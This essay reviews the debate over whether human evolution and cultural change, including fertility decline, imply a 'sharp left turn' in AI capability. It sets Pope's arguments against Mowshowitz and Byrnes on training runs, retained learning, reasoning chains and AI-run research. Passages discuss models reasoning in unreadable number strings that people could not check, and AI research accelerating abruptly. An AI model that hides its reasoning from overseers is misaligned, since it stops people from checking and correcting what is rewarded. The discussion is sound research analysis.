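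Lesley Newson and colleagues developed the point about kin. Because relatives share genes, a woman's next baby adds to her mother's fitness but not to a colleague's. If people tend to encourage births that would add to their own fitness, opinion should favour large families where most conversation is among relatives, and favour them less as people spend more time with others. In *Influences on communication about reproduction* (2007), Newson and colleagues used role-play to study how people judge the reproductive decisions of relatives and of others, and the results supported their assumption about which births people encourage. What people say while playing a part is fairly weak evidence of what they would tell a real daughter, but the experiment tests a step of the argument that population records can't isolate.

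In *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2014), Heidi Colleran and colleagues studied families in 22 Polish communities where birth rates were still high. A community's average education had a larger effect on family size than a woman's own education did. Women with little schooling who lived among well-educated neighbours had fewer children than expected, and they also had better-educated friends and contacts. This is consistent with women picking up ideas about family size from their peers. However, the women were not assigned to communities at random, and educated communities may differ in other ways that discourage large families.

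The Amish of North America, by contrast, commonly have five or more children per family, and their population has roughly doubled every twenty years. Their brains are no slower than their neighbours', but Amish children mostly attend Amish schools, leave at about fourteen and then work among people who share their parents' views. An explanation based on teachers and peers fits this pattern, though religious belief and the rejection of some technology surely matter too.

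Boyd and Richerson's account does require that culture can change faster than genes. If selection could remove a learned preference as quickly as a school could spread it, small families would never have become common. But this comparison is between how fast an attitude spreads and how fast selection responds, and both can be measured in children per generation, without counting brain updates.

### How soon selection could respond

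Suppose 20 women have 30 children between them. Six have none, four have one, five have two, four have three and one has four. The average is 1.5 children per woman, and the variance, a measure of how spread out the numbers are, is also about 1.5. But the average *child* comes from a family of about 2.5 children, because most of the children belong to the larger families.

If all these children grew up to have exactly as many children as their parents did, average family size would rise from 1.5 to 2.5 in a single generation. Real children resemble their parents much less closely. Heritability, in the sense needed here, is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic effects that parents pass on. Write m for average family size, V for its variance and h for its heritability. Then:

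rise in average family size per generation = h × V ÷ m

This follows from Price's equation. The trait is now the number of offspring itself, so its covariance with the number of offspring is its variance. Only the heritable part of the difference reaches the next generation.

The table shows how long fertility would take to return from 1.5 children to 2.1, the usual replacement level, if V stays at 1.5 and a generation lasts 30 years.

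| Heritability (h) | Rise in the first generation | Generations to reach 2.1 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 children | about 14 | about 420 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 children | about 7 | about 210 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 children | about 4 | about 120 |

The middle row is close to one published estimate. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf et al., 2015) attributed about 10 percent of the differences in women's number of children to common gene variants, with a margin of error that includes both of the other rows. Twin studies can give higher figures, but *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?* (Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen, 1999), a study of Danish twins, found that the genetic influence on family size depended on a person's sex and when they were born.

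That dependence is a serious problem for any forecast over several generations. Some genes may increase family size today by making people a little more careless with contraceptive pills, but they would no longer have that effect if most people switched to implants. Selection would then act on whatever genetic differences still affected family size.

Evidence from other species is mixed. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* explains that traps should usually be short-lived, since animals that fall for them leave fewer young, and mentions city moths that have evolved a weaker attraction to artificial light. It adds that a trap can persist if the response to light is too rigidly fixed to evolve. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, selected spider mites for their choice of host plant for ten generations. The mites kept preferring cucumber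 to tomato, even though cucumber had become the worse choice. A formula that assumes a steady supply of heritable differences would have given the wrong result for these mites and could do the same for people.

Selection might also respond too late. Schlaepfer and colleagues point out that a trapped population can die out if it falls below a critical size before it adapts. The human population could shrink a lot before reaching that point. If the whole world had 1.5 children per woman and recovered at the slowest rate in the table, generations would eventually shrink to about a tenth of the present one's size, leaving roughly 800 million people, somewhat fewer than were alive in 1800. At the fastest rate, the population would only halve.

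On these assumptions, selection would need between four and fourteen generations to correct the shortfall if nothing else changed. Birth rates began to fall about six generations ago in most of Europe and only about two generations ago in most other countries, so we should not expect selection to have reversed the decline yet. This conclusion does not depend on how many updates a brain makes in a lifetime.

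### How much faster culture has to be

Other things have changed, of course, and they have pushed family size down much faster than selection could push it up. Fletcher and colleagues use a fuller form of Price's equation, with a second term for how far offspring depart from their parents' choices. They note that parents may transmit those choices through genes, culture or both. For family size, suppose that new attitudes and circumstances lower the average by d children per generation:

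change in average family size = h × V ÷ m − d

The average stops falling when the two parts are equal, which happens when m = h × V ÷ d. Take a heritability of 0.2 and a variance of 1.5. If culture lowers the average by 0.1 children per generation, selection can hold it at three, and the population grows. If culture lowers it by 0.2, the average settles at 1.5, and the population shrinks. In this example, doubling the speed of cultural change is enough to turn growth into decline. These levels are rough because the variance would change along with the average.

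In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz asked why an inner learner would need billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, when being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. He also disputed Pope's condition that selection leaves the learner unsupervised. He argued that reproduction and survival constantly shape culture, and that they kept it closer to fitness when culture changed slowly. Some past cultures, such as Christian monasteries, were very bad at reproducing, but their size remained limited. A monastery depends on other people's children for its recruits, so it can't replace the families around it.

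Pope answered that his list covered only what it would take to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, and that he had never claimed misalignment required all of it. Mowshowitz conceded that he had not fully grasped this distinction, but he still couldn't see why nine orders of magnitude should matter. For fitness, his doubt seems justified. Since 1970, the world average has fallen by about 1.3 births per woman per 27-year generation, roughly 6 to 25 times the first-generation rises in the table. (Some of the fall only offset better survival, so the number of surviving children fell less.) The fall could therefore far outpace selection with a ratio nowhere near a billion.

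Mowshowitz's second point makes speed part of the explanation. Culture that changes quickly can move further from fitness before selection catches up, and retained learning is a large part of why human culture changes quickly. This increases the magnitude of d, but d can be negative, as it would be if each generation learned to want more children than the last. A people that learned twice as fast might have had both reliable contraceptives and safe childbirth a thousand years earlier. Their families could then have become smaller or larger, depending on what they wanted and whom they copied.

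## Whether AI systems discard comparable learning

Pope's conclusion about AI depends on how AI is developed as well as on human prehistory. If AI developers discard what their systems learn, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies, someone could find a way to keep it, and AI capability could jump as he thinks human capability did. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that AI training does not discard a comparable amount of learning that could be kept instead.

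### One large run

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. During training, a program gives the model some text, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this with more text, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, with nothing like death in between to erase what the model has learned.

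To copy evolution, a developer would start a million small models with random weights, train each for a billion steps, note which designs did best and delete all the models. The next million would also start from random weights, with slightly better designs. Nobody builds AI this way, because it would waste almost all the computation. Developers spend most of a budget on one large model, and Pope says they have "already figured out and applied the sharp left turn".

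Developers compare designs on small models before the final training run. OpenAI reported that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. If each trial model used one ten-thousandth of the final run's computation, 1,000 of them would together use only a tenth as much as that run. Pope doubted that all the tuning of GPT-4 had used as much computation as its final training. That was a guess about a single model from 2023, and a company could use more computation on trials than on the finished product. His argument could still hold in that case, because engineers may delete the trial models, but they record which settings worked and use them again.

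His other evidence comes from nested training, in which one learning process adjusts the starting point of another. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, a copy of a model trains briefly on one task, such as telling apart five letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. An outer process measures how well the copy does and shifts the shared starting weights so that later copies learn such tasks better. The program then discards the copy, much as a brain is lost at death. According to Pope, this inner training used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer process. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, a follow-up paper, reported about the same performance after removing almost all, or even all, of the inner computation.

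This is decent evidence that engineers remove a wasteful inner loop when they find one. It is weaker evidence about later systems, because the tasks were small and a ratio of 40 is far smaller than a billion. Pope thought it implausible that the inner process would ever get several orders of magnitude more computation than the outer one, but he was judging by results available in early 2023. Since then, developers have begun training models on long stretches of their own reasoning, which puts a lot of computation back inside each training step.

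As Pope acknowledges, developers also train each new leading model from scratch, without reusing the computation that went into its predecessors. That computation is much more than a trial model uses, but each leading model uses several times as much as the one before, so the discarded runs are small by comparison. If every run uses r times as much computation as the last, all the earlier runs together use at most 1/(r − 1) times as much as the latest.

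| Growth from one model to the next (r) | All earlier runs combined, compared with the latest |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.11 times |
| 4 times | 0.33 times |
| 2 times | equal |
| 1.1 times | 10 times |
| No growth | as many times as there were earlier runs |

Animals belong in the last row. A rat learns about as much in its life as its mother did, so a thousand generations lose about a thousand lifetimes' worth of learning. A developer whose training runs grow tenfold each time would add at most 11 percent to the latest run by recovering the learning from all the earlier ones, and probably less, since successive models learn many of the same things from much the same text.

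The table also shows that Pope's argument depends on budgets continuing to grow. If spending levelled off for many model generations, discarded training would accumulate as lost learning does for rats, and a way to reuse it would be more useful.

AI could have a reserve of computing power rather than of lost learning. A commenter on *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a copy of Pope's essay, describes a scenario in which developers run short of new text and go years without a better training method, until somebody finds one that works extremely well. The computers already in use could then suddenly do what would have taken 100 times as many. The commenter sees no particular reason to expect so large a leap, and points out that any sudden improvement in methods would have the same effect.

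### Two meanings of a lifetime

The discussion so far treats a training run as the AI counterpart of an animal's life. But most people encounter AI models in conversations, which end very differently from training runs. In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, or getting it to work something out, then opening a new chat to see whether it still knows. He contrasts this with what a person would remember, and considers the way AI systems learn very obviously inefficient.

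A model can learn a lot within one conversation. If a user describes the rules of an invented card game, the model may play it competently a minute later. It does this by using the text of the conversation, which has to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Its weights don't change, so when the user opens a new chat, the model no longer has the rules.

On this view, training resembles evolution and each conversation resembles a life. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, argue for something close to the first half of this comparison. They describe language models as products of extremely fast evolution in an environment made of text, and they reject the usual description of training as learning. The comparison is loose, since training corrects a model after each batch of text, while natural selection acts only through differences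 in reproduction. Still, no single part of an AI system's history is the correct one to count as its lifetime, and the answer to Pope's question depends on which part is chosen.

| AI counterpart of a lifetime | Slower process around it | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Developers choosing designs and data | The weights |
| A chain of reasoning during training | The training run | A small change in the weights |
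| A conversation after training | Later rounds of training | Nothing in the weights, unless developers train on a record of it |

The last row could involve a lot of text. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day, each 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), would process ten trillion tokens in 100 days. A single reader would need more than 317,000 years to read them at one token per second, as a commenter on *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* calculated.

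But this total doesn't measure lost learning, just as ten million ape lifetimes don't if each ape worked out how to crack the same nut. Most of the conversations would be about things like spreadsheets, recipes and emails, and the model would already have known nearly everything it said. If one conversation in a million produced something new to the model and useful to other people, the service would lose 100 such results a day, or 36,500 a year. Those results might be very valuable, but nobody could tell from the number of tokens.

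### Reasoning that training can reach

The middle row of the table describes something that hardly existed when Pope wrote his essay. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To improve this reasoning, developers have a model try problems with known answers several times each, then adjust its weights to make the reasoning from successful attempts more likely. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks OpenAI's o1 probably learned this way.

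A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether extremely long chains of reasoning on hard problems should revive the comparison with evolution. Pope had said that only a developer who met three unlikely conditions would repeat the human case, and the commenter thought these chains more or less met them. The reward is for a correct answer and doesn't refer to human values. Most of the work happens inside each training step, and the outer process usually doesn't intervene while a chain is under way.

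The numbers fit less well, because even a very long chain of 50,000 tokens has about 24,000 times fewer steps than the 1.2 billion brain updates Pope counts in a human generation. Also, writing a token changes only the text the model will read next, whereas a brain update, as Pope uses the term, changes the learner itself.

Another commenter replied with two further differences. The first is that training can adjust the weights based on the content of a chain, not only on whether it succeeded. Suppose a model tries a geometry problem eight times and solves it twice, both times by drawing an extra line across the figure. Training makes the words in those two chains more probable, so the model becomes slightly more likely to draw an extra line the next time. If natural selection worked like this, a rat that learned to turn left at the third corner of a maze would have pups with an inborn tendency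 to turn left there.

In this example, a verdict of right or wrong provides at most 1 bit of feedback per attempt, about the limit that Yudkowsky's essay gives for selection in a mammal species per generation. But training applies that bit to a complete written record of what the model tried, whereas selection has no such record of an animal's life. The method is still crude because it often credits every step in a successful attempt, including useless or mistaken ones, and it may take many problems to separate those from the steps that helped.

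The second difference is that a model keeps what it learned in earlier training instead of starting again from random weights after each chain. The commenter says this learning includes a representation of human values. A brain, by contrast, begins life with nothing like a concept of genetic fitness. But representing human values doesn't guarantee good behaviour, just as many adults today understand genetic fitness without pursuing it.

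The commenter also expected developers to move away from written reasoning, because human language isn't the best medium for every problem. A model might then reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read, which the commenter thought would make it impossible to train on the content. That may go too far, since training could still adjust the weights that produce the hidden steps, but people would find it much harder to check what they were rewarding.

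A chain of reasoning that a model writes during training has some lasting effect on the model, but one it writes for a customer after training has none, even if it contains a better idea.

### Keeping what a model learns in use

The simplest remedy is to take notes. Many AI assistants can now save a few lines about one conversation and read them at the start of another, so Kulveit's test would sometimes give a different result today. If an engineer and an assistant exchange 100,000 words about a bridge and the assistant saves a 200-word note, it keeps 1/500 of the text, which is twenty times the share that Pope assumes people pass on.

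Such notes don't give the assistant anything like human culture. They take up room in the context window, so new ones eventually replace old ones or go into a file that the assistant must search. As in the simple stock model, steady additions stop increasing the total once losses match them. The notes also usually serve only one user, so a thousand engineers may explain the same thing to a thousand copies of the model.

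Notes can record conclusions much more easily than skills. In the discussion under *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a commenter argues that learning in the weights can do things that reading in the context window can't. The commenter thinks no ten minutes of sights and sounds could give a person a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch, even if many clones of that person worked together. This comparison is only an intuition, and context windows have become much longer since 2023. But it explains why better notes might leave most of the problem unsolved.

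Another participant replied that developers can usually move such learning into the weights fairly easily. They let a model think for a long time, keep its best answers, and train it to give those answers directly. The participant added that learning how to learn may not transfer as easily.

Developers can pass knowledge from one model to another in much the same way. A comment on *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* describes the usual method as training the second model on an enormous number of examples that the first has written in ordinary language. The second model has to rebuild the knowledge in its own weights, as a child does when she listens to her uncle talk about mushrooms. The comment mentions a report by the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that a format better suited to AI models would be far more efficient. If he is right, developers may still be able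 to make copying between models faster, but this would not recover anything that had been deleted.

*Iterative RandOpt*, a method described on an MIT website, combines this kind of teaching with something like natural selection. The program makes many copies of a model and adds small random changes to each copy's weights. It picks the copies that do best on a task, trains a single successor on their outputs, and repeats the process with that successor. The copies learn nothing during their trials, so deleting the unsuccessful ones loses only computation, whereas evolution's waste, in Pope's sense, requires individuals that learn a great deal before they disappear.

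Cook (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether artificial learners can build up knowledge over generations, as people do. Cook trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and used two kinds of generation. In the first, each generation lasts for one episode of a task. The agents' weights stay fixed, and a new agent benefits from its predecessor only by observing it and using what it sees, much as a language model uses its context window. In the second, each generation is a period of training, and what the agents learn goes into their weights. Cook likens the first to accumulating knowledge and the second to accumulating skill.

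Accumulation appeared when the training balanced learning from others with learning alone. Agents that only imitate can't outperform their teachers, as in Rogers's model of copying, while those that only explore have to learn everything themselves. The accumulating agents also did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This complicates Pope's view that one long run is the efficient choice. A new learner with a good teacher may try things that an old learner with fixed habits no longer tries. But the agents were tested on simple simulated tasks, and the result doesn't show that a developer should split a language model's training into generations.

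Researchers are still studying more gradual ways of learning continuously. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google Research say the field has not yet answered how language models can keep learning and memorizing. Their approach, Nested Learning, treats a model as a set of learning problems, some inside others and some side by side. That would replace Pope's two levels with many, and the useful question about each would be how much of what it learns reaches the slower levels around it.

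At present, an ordinary language model stores nothing it learns from a conversation in its weights. An assistant that keeps notes saves a small part as text, and developers may add some of the rest months later by training a new model on selected records. Models retain far more of what they learn during training.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Keeping more of this learning would not necessarily set off rapid progress. Byrnes makes this point in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* by dividing progress into three parts: generating and passing on ideas, selecting the better ones, and building on the ones that survive, with no fixed end. He thinks Pope covers only the first part. Language models clearly can take in and pass on ideas in bulk, so Pope is right that AI is closer to humans than to other animals in this respect. A sharp change could still come when AI systems acquire the other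 two.

Selection matters even when transmission is plentiful. Suppose each model in a series is trained entirely on statements written by the one before, and gets a tenth of its predecessor's true statements wrong. After seven generations, fewer than half of the original truths are left. If a checker catches and corrects nine out of ten new mistakes, 93 percent survive, even though the models pass on the same number of statements.

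In some fields, computers can check results. A chess program can play against itself and learn from the results, because the rules determine who has won. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean can confirm that a formal proof is correct, so a model can search for proofs and train on those that pass. Byrnes notes that people built up mathematics without proof assistants. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics.

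Byrnes attributes this to what he calls discernment, the ability to tell whether an idea makes sense and fits with everything else one knows. Pope had said that a system can teach itself in any field where it can distinguish good outputs from bad ones, by producing many, scoring them and training on the best. Byrnes agrees with this, but adds that human discernment itself improves with practice. People who think about mathematics for years get better at sensing which ideas are promising, even when nobody tells them the answer.

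Pope is more doubtful about how far self-teaching can go. He told Mowshowitz that in most fields the scores eventually stop reflecting real quality, and training on the highest-scoring outputs no longer helps. A model that writes business plans could learn to write plans that score well but would fail in practice. Chess and formal proof are unusual because their scoring is harder to exploit. This disagreement may matter more for forecasts than anything about the rate of brain updates, since it concerns whether a system can keep adding to what it has learned faster than it adds errors.

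They also disagree about how much new evidence an AI system would need. Pope expects AI systems to have trouble extending their abilities to a new field without gathering data from it, just as scientific theory can go only so far without experiments. Byrnes replies in his review that science needs evidence, but judgement drives and directs its progress. One researcher may learn far more than another from the same number of measurements, and may find the answer to a question in papers that others published years ago and analysed badly. Byrnes says this happens all the time in his own neuroscience work. Both points can be true, because better judgement reduces the number of experiments a scientist needs, but not to zero.

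Byrnes imagines a cynic objecting that people don't have much discernment either. The cynic sees little progress in moral philosophy, economics and military strategy, which lack a reliable outside judge. Byrnes thinks the objection has some truth but is far too strong.

In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have all three parts to any significant degree. They could often recognise that an idea was wrong, but the correction lasted only as long as the text stayed in the context window. By contrast, a person who notices a mistake can stop believing it for good, and a healthy science removes it from the next textbook. Models could also accumulate improvements during training, but Byrnes thought this was partly tied to what people already knew. He warned that unreleased systems might soon make his description outdated.

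Training on problems with checkable answers has since become a central part of AI development, and it does combine selection with lasting changes to the weights. It works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. It is less clear how well the gains carry over to fields where a program can't, and Byrnes had heard that early reasoning models got slightly worse at poetry.

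His argument fits the evidence from animals well. A herd of bighorn sheep can pass on a route for centuries and choose better routes over time, but once it has found the best one, there is nothing further to build on it. If AI systems can already receive and transmit knowledge as people do, and lack only a general ability to judge it and build on it, then Pope could be wrong to expect smooth progress even if he is right that they have no reserve of deleted learning.

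### AI systems that do AI research

Pope allowed that AI capability could still rise very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expected each to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did in humans, because neither would suddenly release a process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it. He also thought AI systems doing AI research had no parallel in human evolution, since people have never been able to redesign their own brains.

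Mowshowitz replied that the parallels were close. He compared AI systems that improve the training of other AI systems to people who work out how to teach others, and AI systems that collect training data to people who prepare lessons for their children. Pope attributes the human rise to these human activities. Mowshowitz also saw no reason why progress should not accelerate by orders of magnitude if many copies of an AI system could do research as well as a person and much faster. Automating research tasks one at a time might spread this acceleration over several years, but he thought it would still be abrupt compared with thousands of years of farming and centuries of industry.

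Pope answered that the resemblance was low for AI research and moderate for the search for data. He added that a sharp left turn requires alignment to fail as well as rapid progress. That is a fair reading of Soares, but it leaves Mowshowitz's question about pace largely open.

Research can be slow for reasons that have little to do with how fast the researcher thinks. A commenter on *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* imagines a person who takes a week to design an experiment with a 50 percent chance of success, and an AI system that takes an hour to design one with a 75 percent chance. Either experiment then takes three weeks to run. The person averages one success every 56 days and the AI system one every 28, so the AI system is only twice as productive even though it designs experiments more than a hundred times as fast. The families who smoked fish faced the same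 limit, because they had to wait for winter to find out which method worked.

The example is too pessimistic if an AI system can run many experiments at once, learn from smaller ones or choose better questions. The first two need computing power, however, and a laboratory's supply is limited.

An AI system that takes over only part of the research also has a limited effect on the total time. If it did a quarter of a laboratory's work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 75 percent of the previous time, making it about 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace, the system would have to do half the work instantly. This calculation leaves out any help it gives with work led by people, and any research that nobody would have attempted without it.

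The same arithmetic partly supports Mowshowitz, because the limit on research speed rises steeply as the last tasks are automated. With 90 percent of the work done instantly, research could go ten times as fast, and with 99 percent, a hundred times. A company could therefore hand over most of its research and speed up only modestly, then speed up a great deal when it handed over the last few tasks. Three-week experiments would prevent this unless AI systems also found quicker ones.

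Whether the process sustains itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose better AI saves a laboratory 10 weeks, the improvements it makes in that time save another 10r weeks, those lead to a further 10r² weeks, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total saving is 10 ÷ (1 − r) weeks, which is 20 weeks when r is 0.5 and 100 weeks when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until the laboratory hits some other limit, such as a shortage of chips.

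In the stock model, the same kind of threshold separates a culture that stalls from one that keeps growing. The share of research that AI systems do could keep rising whether r is above or below 1. A laboratory might hand all its easy improvements to an AI system and find each new one harder than the last, or hand over only a few tasks and find that those tasks were the bottleneck.
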